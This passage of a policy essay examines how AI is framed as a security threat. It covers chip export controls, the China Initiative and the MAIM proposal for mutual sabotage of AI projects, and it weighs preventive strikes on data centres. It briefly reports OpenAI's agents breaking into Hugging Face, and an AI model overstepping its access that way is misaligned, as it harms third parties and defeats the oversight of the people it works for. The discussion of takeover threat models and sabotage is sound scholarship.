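The next step in the argument is that inaction is also a choice, with its own harms. Transformer reports that Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if allowed to build powerful AI first. Governments don't normally have to justify leaving trade alone, but if doing so means allowing China to win, anyone who wants to sell chips has to justify the sale.

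Finally, under these frames the drawbacks of acting become secondary. Biden's senior officials wanted to keep China from winning, a view Transformer sums up as "nothing else matters." Hegseth likewise put speed ahead of alignment.

People who fear bioterrorism can argue the same way without mentioning China. They can say that a pandemic could kill a billion people, that models improve every few months, that nobody can recall published weights, and that Gates expects his monitoring law to be only a small burden.

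According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), securitization theory holds that a speaker must present a threat as both existential and immediate before an audience will accept emergency measures. A speaker can meet these conditions by warning of a total loss and saying that little time remains. Treating inaction as a choice and playing down the costs then help answer objections the audience would normally raise.

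The larger the possible loss, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify a restriction. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a restriction would do 20. The restriction is worth having if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. If the loss is unlimited, any reduction in the chance justifies a restriction, however much harm the restriction does. But if losing to China and losing control of AI are both unlimited losses, the same reasoning would require America both to race and to stop. Choosing between these policies requires estimating how likely each disaster is and how much a given measure would change the odds, which the four steps let people skip.

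Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

A measure can be a bad one even when all four steps are true. In the summer of 1940, Britain faced conquest and had very little time. It interned about 27,000 Germans, Austrians and Italians, many of them Jewish refugees from Hitler, and released most of them over the next year or so. The danger was as great as the government thought, but interning the refugees did very little to reduce it.

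### From chip controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

Jake Sullivan explained the reasoning behind the chip controls in September 2022, three weeks before they came out. He said the United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This aim has no natural stopping point, because a larger lead is always better. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a narrower purpose, to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

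The controls grew as buyers and sellers found ways around them. The table draws on HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* and a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Covered chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits, and added more countries |
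| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide and controls on some model weights |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of chips abroad and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

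Most of these were "interim final rules", which take effect before they are opened to public comment. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with a 60-day comment period. There is a good reason to act first, because buyers who hear of a coming ban will stock up. But after four years of interim rules, it has become normal to make chip policy in haste.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States has come to a nonproliferation policy for AI. It let a small group of allies buy chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries, and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which hardly any developer had reached at the time.

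The control on weights had two large gaps. It exempted open-weight models, which terrorists could obtain most easily, because it makes no sense to require an export licence for a file that anyone can download. A licensing requirement also could not stop spies from stealing weights. The control would mainly have governed where American companies could run their best models abroad and how well the data centres there had to protect them.

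The Trump administration dropped the rule days before it was due to take effect, after chip companies and friendly governments protested. The rule would have limited chip sales to most countries, so people who want the world to run on American technology had good reason to be pleased.

Writing the replacement rule took a year and a half. HeadTopics reports that in the meantime, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule also deletes the control on model weights. The United States now requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, but it has no export control written for the weights of a model like GPT-6 Astra, which its developer rates as a critical cyber danger.

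### Selling some chips and chasing others

The sale of H200s to China fits neither frame well. The chips have to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express, so the tariff could have raised as much as $600 million in three months. Collecting revenue from these sales is hard to reconcile with treating the technology as comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not been racing consistently.

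The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In November his agency introduced the most far-reaching restrictions since the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, a measure based on a chip's peak speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also affects a company that only wants to run a shopping assistant for customers in Jakarta. But a higher threshold would be easier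 to evade by renting from many small data centres, so the rule adds up the chips in data centres that work together.

Other countries may also face penalties for tolerating evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export status among those that Washington says it may consider. Malaysia and Thailand now have to police their data centres partly because of a race for superintelligence in which they are not competing.

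### Evidence that the controls worked

Chinese executives have provided some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies. After the November rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The head of a listed company is usually reluctant to tell investors that a rule will hurt it, though Lau may also have wanted to embarrass Washington. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, though he has also said it can't afford to train the largest models.

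Analysts quoted in the Chinese state press similarly concede that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The article also cites a CNBC report that such controls, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027.

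DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls and could legally sell to China until the rules changed in October 2023. R1's success is good evidence that the first version of the controls was badly drafted. It is much weaker evidence about the later versions, though people often cite it as proof that the controls failed.

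The controls still have large gaps. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Epoch AI's middle estimate is that about a third of the chips in China were smuggled in. If a quarter of China's computing power is rented abroad and a third of the rest comes from smuggled chips, then China gets half of the total by ways around the controls, some of them legal. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different dates, but it suggests that better enforcement would matter more than another list of banned chips.

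There is also technical evidence of evasion. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. But the patterns don't show where the chips were, so a developer could have used a smuggled server in Hangzhou or a rented one in Malaysia, for example.

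Enforcement has been slow. American authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted chips to China, and blacklisted it only in November 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, an American maker of AI servers, in a smuggling case. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years, so newer chips may have replaced the smuggled ones by the time a case ends.

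### Evidence that they backfired

China aimed to build its own chip industry long before the export controls, though critics usually complain that the controls pushed it to do so. A 2015 government plan called for the country to make 70 percent of the chips it needed by 2025, and the state was subsidizing chipmakers years before the controls.

The controls did more to change which chips Chinese companies wanted. Before 2022, engineers at Alibaba or ByteDance had little reason to choose Huawei's chips, which were slower and had worse software. Huawei gained customers when Nvidia's best chips became unavailable, as Huang had warned. The benefit to Huawei has been modest so far, since Epoch AI estimates that it still produces only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does. American restrictions on fast memory probably help limit its production.

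Beijing's reaction to the H200 is better evidence that the controls did harm. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). After three years of bans, Chinese officials had learned that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. China's refusal was a considerable setback for those who hoped to make it dependent on American chips, though it helped those who wanted China to have fewer of them.

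China has also retaliated by restricting mineral exports, so controls meant to weaken its military have made some American weapons harder to build. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced its restrictions on memory chips, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in radars, night-vision equipment and ammunition. It later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The think tank CSIS estimates that Chinese exports of rare earths to the United States stayed about 75 percent below their earlier level even after the 2025 trade truce.

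The cost to Nvidia is easy to exaggerate. The Vanguard USA reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut the company's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. A ban mostly changes who gets the chips while demand exceeds supply, but it would cost Nvidia much more if supply caught up.

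The controls have probably reduced China's computing power by a lot. They have been much less successful at keeping Chinese models far behind, which is what most people in Washington care about. It is unclear whether the controls have weakened the Chinese armed forces, since an army can do a great deal with a few thousand chips and a free model.

### Scientists under suspicion

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The theft was real. The programme wasn't specifically about AI, but the reasoning was similar, that China was taking American technology and would take more if the United States waited. By late 2021 *MIT Technology Review* had counted about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. In many of the later cases,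 prosecutors accused professors of failing to declare Chinese funding or positions, but not of spying.

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials said he had not been required to disclose them. In February 2022 the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the programme that had included his case. Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, said he had found no racial bias in the cases but that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression of bias.

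The programme may have driven away the scientists America most needed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and some who considered leaving may stay. But even a few departures matter in a field that relies so heavily on Chinese researchers.

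In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney (2024) connects the talk of an AI arms race that surrounds such policies with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". The "yellow peril" was a racist fear, common in the West from the late 19th century, that Asians would overrun it. The connection matters because a Chinese American chemist's ancestry can look like a reason to distrust her if the contest is seen as one between civilizations rather than governments. A study of rhetoric can't show how far such ideas influenced prosecutors, who also had real thefts to deal with.

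Prosecutors don't need a special programme to pursue those thefts. In March 2024, two years after the China Initiative ended, they charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies. They used ordinary laws and evidence of what he had done.

China's travel limits suggest that it treats its own AI researchers as a strategic asset too. A company can reasonably ask engineers not to take model weights to a conference, but taking away their passports also keeps them from the informal meetings where American and Chinese scientists discuss safety. American suspicion also encourages Chinese scientists to go home, where the travel limits make it harder for them to leave again, a combined effect that neither country intended.

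### Pressure on companies and the public

A government can also use security powers against domestic companies. In February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. That is a fair reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't make Anthropic a sabotage risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

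Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would affect many more Americans. Singh reports that developers at a leading Chinese laboratory fear Washington will restrict or ban such models. A rule against running them in power stations would affect few people and guard against a serious danger. A general ban would affect every small company that uses them because they are free, and officials could hardly enforce it because thousands of people have already downloaded the models.

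Secrecy could become the most damaging restriction, though Rendall and colleagues note that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment someone thought of it, whether or not that person worked for the government. Wartime secrecy had also made it easier for officials to ignore dissent. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition against using the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender, but it never reached President Truman.

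Developers can keep model weights secret and still disclose accidents. The public learned how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because both companies disclosed it and outside investigators published what they found. If the project had been classified, another company might have learned of the same danger only by having its own accident.

### The harm of doing too little

Governments can reasonably treat AI as a security matter. Export controls are milder than a crash programme or an attack on a rival's data centres. Officials can also reverse them, as Trump did for the H200 chip, whereas nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public. When it is unclear how dangerous something is, governments have good reason to restrict the irreversible step first and debate it afterwards. But some effects of restrictions are also hard to reverse. A scientist who has moved her laboratory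 to Shanghai may not come back, and lifting the ban on H200s did not restore China's trust in American suppliers.

Matthew Rendall makes a stronger argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). Macrosecuritization means treating something as an existential threat to all of humanity, whereas ordinary securitization usually concerns a threat to one state. Rendall thinks governments failed to macrosecuritize the atomic bomb. According to his forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed when the bomb was new about whether it endangered all of humanity or called for extraordinary measures. It also seemed useful because it appeared to make wars less frequent. Countries came to rely on it and have never given it up. He thinks the same could happen with climate engineering and possibly with AI.

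Relying on nuclear weapons is dangerous because small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). Nobody knows the true figure, but each peaceful year makes people feel safer even though it doesn't reduce the risk. Rendall and colleagues fear that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent in the same way.

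Rendall's argument supports taking AI's dangers seriously, but it offers little support for the arms race. From 1945 on, Washington and Moscow treated nuclear weapons as a matter of national security, and so they built tens of thousands of them. A government can spend billions to keep AI from China and still neglect a danger it shares with China.

### Telling prudence from its appearance

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends managing risks instead of identifying threats, and bringing AI into ordinary policymaking wherever possible. The difference is partly one of questions. Someone looking for threats asks who the enemy is, while someone managing a risk asks how likely a harm is and what would reduce it. Ordinary policymaking can be too slow for a danger that grows every few months, so emergency measures will sometimes be right. A government that wants one should still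 be able to answer these questions:

- What harm does the measure prevent, and what is the evidence for that harm?
- How much of the harm will remain once rivals and smugglers have adapted?
- Would a narrower measure do nearly as well?
- Who bears the costs, and does the measure increase the danger in some other way?
- Would the government keep the measure if it were offered money or a trade deal to drop it?
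- What evidence would lead the government to end it?

The China Initiative does badly on these questions even though the harm it targeted was real. Prosecutors already had narrower tools, and the initiative mostly hurt people who had stolen nothing. China's confiscation of passports has the same fault if a rule about what researchers may carry or say abroad would be enough. Screening synthetic DNA orders does much better, because it targets a known route to a dangerous virus, places little burden on honest scientists and applies regardless of nationality.

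Chip controls work well for limiting China's computing power but less well as a defence against terrorists, who need far fewer chips. Washington has also been willing to bargain with its export restrictions, which is awkward if they are meant to protect security. In late 2025, as part of a trade truce, it suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Governments do trade away real security measures in arms control treaties, but there the other side gives up weapons in return. A government that accepts tariff revenue or soybean purchases instead either thinks the danger is modest or has not considered it carefully.

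Washington has not said what would make it lift the chip controls. It could commit to reviewing them every two years and publishing estimates of how much they had reduced China's computing power and how much they had helped Huawei. If Huawei could one day sell Chinese developers all the good chips they wanted, a ban on older American chips would deny those developers almost nothing and should end.

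## How the frames justify sabotage and preventive attack

Export controls slow a rival's AI by withholding chips. A government that believes the winner of an AI arms race will dominate permanently, and that it has very little time to prevent an unbearable loss, may decide that export controls aren't enough and that it should damage the rival's AI projects before they succeed. If it also sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction, it has precedents for doing so, because states have bombed reactors and sabotaged enrichment plants to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons.

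MAIM, the plan for mutual sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is the best-known proposal of this kind. The paper presents it as a way to avoid war, because the threat of sabotage could keep both the United States and China from racing to superintelligence.

### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence endangers a state whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival can, it may dominate everyone else, and if it can't, the AI may. A state that believes this would rather disable the project than wait to find out. With the United States in the lead, events would run roughly like this:

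1. Chinese intelligence learns that an American developer is about to let huge numbers of AI systems do AI research by themselves. The authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the likeliest route to sudden dominance.
2. China warns Washington that it regards this as a bid for dominance, and begins covert sabotage to set the work back.
3. If the project continues, China turns to open cyberattacks on data centres, then possibly to missile strikes on them, and in the worst case to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.
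4. American leaders foresee all this and hold the developer back.

The United States could threaten a Chinese project in the same way. Strategists call such a series of steps an escalation ladder, and each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed itself. But under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it would strike a rival that had not yet attacked anyone.

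### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the incentives of the great powers. The data centres that train the most advanced models are large, easy to find and impossible to defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and saboteurs would still have years to get at it during construction.

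The motive also has some precedent. The paper says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument published in TIME, asks American readers to imagine that Beijing had overtaken the American laboratories and was on the verge of self-improving AI. Readers who would want Washington to act in that case can hardly expect Beijing to do nothing if the positions were reversed.

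They also claim that governments could make this situation safer by managing it deliberately. The two powers would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also allow inspections, so that neither mistook an ordinary chatbot service for a bid for superintelligence. The standoff would last only until they could check each other's AI development well enough to proceed slowly together.

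The threat of sabotage or preventive attack appeals to people who fear both Chinese dominance and loss of control over AI, because it offers a way to slow AI development that doesn't depend on trust. But governments have an incentive to act on this threat only if their leaders believe that superintelligence is near and would be decisive, and there is little sign that China's leaders believe this.

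### Seeing the danger and drawing the line

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no single event like a missile launch, which satellites can detect within moments. Suppose AI systems do 40 percent of a company's research one year, 60 percent the next and 80 percent the year after. A rival might fear the result, but it could not name a day on which the company had crossed a line. Strategists call this kind of gradual advance "salami slicing", after the way someone can take a whole sausage in slices too thin to fight over.

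David Abecassis makes this objection most systematically in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He draws on established research to list what deterrence needs, starting with a red line that a state must cross to get what it wants and that its rival can monitor. He thinks fully automated AI research is far too late a line, because a state that crosses it may gain a decisive advantage almost immediately. An earlier line is hard to define, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will do, and foreign spies have less information than they do.

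Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the reasoning circular. China is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage if America crosses a line, but it can't tell whether America has crossed the line until it can inspect. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief.

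*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers objections to deterrence. It says that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves a rival time to act. It also denies that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid.

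The example is good, but everyone notices when a power grid goes down. A vague threat meant to deter a visible act is much easier to understand than one meant to deter progress inside a laboratory.

Two other replies from Hendrycks and Khoja also conflict. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, since the fear of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. Elsewhere they say that if talks fail, a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, which it can't do if the attack is anonymous. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so American engineers might mistake Chinese sabotage for a fault, or the reverse.

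AI agents could cause the same confusion. If, during a crisis, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might reasonably think the sabotage had begun.

### What sabotage could achieve

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined country. Developers watch their training runs closely and can usually go back to an earlier version, so an attack delays a project but seldom ends it. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never forced either to stop. He acknowledges that a few exercises prove little.

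His point matters because strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. A state deters by denial when it convinces a rival that an action will fail, and by punishment when it convinces the rival that it will suffer too much even if the action succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, but if sabotage only delays a project and the prize is world dominance, a rival may accept the delay. The attacker would then have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on unrelated targets, which is punishment and far more likely to end in war.

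Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a similar doubt about missile strikes in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block the attack altogether.

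Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. A rival that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may choose less dangerous methods if the threat applies mainly to automated research. A rival that ignores every warning at least reveals its intentions. These benefits are real but much smaller than the original promise that "no power dares attempt" to seize a monopoly.

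### The danger of escalation

Wildeford and Delaney think a Chinese threat of attack may not be believable, because carrying it out could be suicidal. They note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington could encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation.

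Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Each superpower could wait in a crisis because it knew that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Under MAIM, each would have to act on poor intelligence before it was too late. He and his RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and colleagues also warn that a government whose systems have been covertly sabotaged may overestimate its strength in a confrontation and refuse to back down when it should.

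Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these complaints apply to the race to superintelligence in general. They say fear and bad intelligence would tempt states to attack even if nobody had written about MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely. They have a point, since a crisis is safer with a hotline and warnings that states understand.

But Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", so that sabotage is a form of self-defence. This argument depends mostly on the frame, since a company that trains a large model has killed nobody, and its government may not know what the company is doing. Executives in both countries openly aim for superintelligence. If stating that aim and building data centres amounted to an act of war, each country could already claim the right to attack the other.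 Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the claim to a serious bid for sole control, but the attacker would decide what counted as serious.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later reviewed the debate and put rough numbers on it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI effectively enough to delay it by six months or more, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one person's guesses, but they show how someone can think each step of MAIM is likely and still think the whole sequence is unlikely. They also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks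 and the United States doesn't back down, risking a world war.

### A treaty that air strikes would enforce

Some people would accept attacks on data centres for the sake of safety, whichever country was ahead. In *Time* in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the ban, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI quotes him. He thought governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, because he expected superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

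Newspapers and opponents often repeat the phrase about air strikes but leave out the treaty, which is more important. Under MAIM, each power keeps developing AI and decides for itself when the other has gone too far, whereas Yudkowsky's ban would also bind the countries that enforced it. Violations of the ban would also be easier to detect, because inspectors can count chips in a building more easily than they can judge how much research an AI is doing. Abecassis similarly wants to move MAIM's red line to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, but this would also stop a good deal of useful AI.

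Like Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and his co-authors think force may be necessary. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and they expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They disagree with Yudkowsky about whether governments should use force to keep a balance between two AI powers or to keep anyone from building superintelligence.

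A treaty would not make it safe to strike a great power. A country that refused to sign has not agreed to the penalty, and if it has nuclear weapons, bombing it is as dangerous with a treaty as without one. The plan makes more sense if the United States and China both sign and the violator is small. But those two countries and their partners control nearly all the supply of advanced chips, so they could usually stop a small violator by cutting off its chip supply.

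### When an attack appears to pay

Whether an attack is prudent depends on a few quantities that leaders have to estimate. Let p be the chance that a rival's project causes a ruinous loss L, and r the share of that danger that an attack would remove. Let C be the direct cost of the attack, q the chance that it starts a war, and W the harm such a war would do. The attack pays if

r·p·L > C + q·W

Take a 5 percent chance of a loss of 1,000, and an attack that removes 20 percent of the danger. The benefit is 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10. Let the attack cost 5 directly and carry a 2 percent chance of a war that would also do 1,000 units of harm. The cost is then 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25, so attacking is a bad idea. The numbers are only illustrative, but small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer:

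| Assumption | Benefit | Cost | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 25 | No |
| The attacker ignores the chance of war | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| The attacker assumes complete success (r = 100%) | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| The attacker treats the loss as certain (p = 100%) | 200 | 25 | Yes |

Each of the last three rows corresponds to a claim people make about AI. Someone who calls sabotage cheap and deniable is ignoring the risk of war. Someone who says that data centres can't be defended may be assuming that destroying them would end the danger, when the rival could rebuild. Someone who says that whoever comes first will rule the world is treating a disputed forecast as fact.

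People who honestly disagree about the probabilities can also reach different answers. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack is worthwhile if the chance of ruin is above 12.5 percent, and Yudkowsky puts it far above that. It is also worthwhile if the chance of war is below half a percent. The chance could be that low for a raid on a terrorist group running a stolen model in a rented building. If the raid removed 90 percent of the danger and carried no risk of war, the benefit would be 45 and the harm 5. An attack by one nuclear power on another would carry a far higher risk of war.

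The formula compares attacking with doing nothing, which is seldom the only alternative. An inspection agreement that removed just 10 percent of the danger and cost 1 would be worth 4, while the attack in the first row is worth minus 15. Even if the attacker is right to ignore the chance of war, the attack is worth only 5.

### The one percent doctrine

American leaders have used the reasoning in the table's last row before. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney heard in November 2001 that Pakistani scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind argued that this reasoning shaped later government decisions, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

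President Bush and his officials said Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme, and warned against waiting for proof in the form of a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. Cheney's rule seemed to give a clear answer only because he applied it to one danger. If the attacker in the example treats a 2 percent chance of war as certain too, the expected loss from attacking is 1,005, against a benefit of 200.

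Iraq also shows that intelligence about foreign weapons programs can be wrong. Foreign inspectors worked there for years in the 1990s and returned in late 2002, and they knew how to recognize the laboratories and stockpiles they were looking for. An intelligence agency trying to judge how close a foreign company is to superintelligence would have less access and a much vaguer idea of what to look for.

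### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the target was highly autocratic. In a later article, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that bombing had sometimes delayed a nuclear programme.

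China is an autocracy whose aims differ sharply from America's, and the two countries fought each other in the Korean War. By these measures, the risk of an attack looks worrying. But both countries now have nuclear weapons, and none of the targets in the study had them.

Supporters of preventive attack most often cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but after the 1991 Gulf War, Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making America's job easier. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study using Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb before the attack but had no proper weapons programme. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The secret programme took a slower technical route and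 wasted a lot of money, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The programme ended only because of the Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

An attack can strengthen the program it was meant to stop, in which case r in the formula is negative. The bombing in Iraq destroyed one reactor but gave the government a stronger reason to build a bomb. The Chinese government now treats AGI as one topic among many. If Americans sabotaged Chinese laboratories, it might make AGI a national priority and might move the work somewhere harder to find.

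In 2007, years after striking Osirak, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria never rebuilt it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the spring of 2026 the two countries were at war. Even a state that can bomb almost at will may have to keep bombing. Unlike China, Iran also could not destroy American cities in return.

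The closest parallel to AI is the attack on China's nuclear programme that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered but never carried out. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about the idea, but he showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American officials had greatly feared a nuclear-armed Mao, yet President Nixon visited him in Beijing less than eight years later. The decision not to attack may have turned out well by luck, but an attack would also have depended on luck.

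### Would leaders attack over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would make a preventive attack more or less likely. It considers both states that attack to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves and states that attack to deny those advantages to others.

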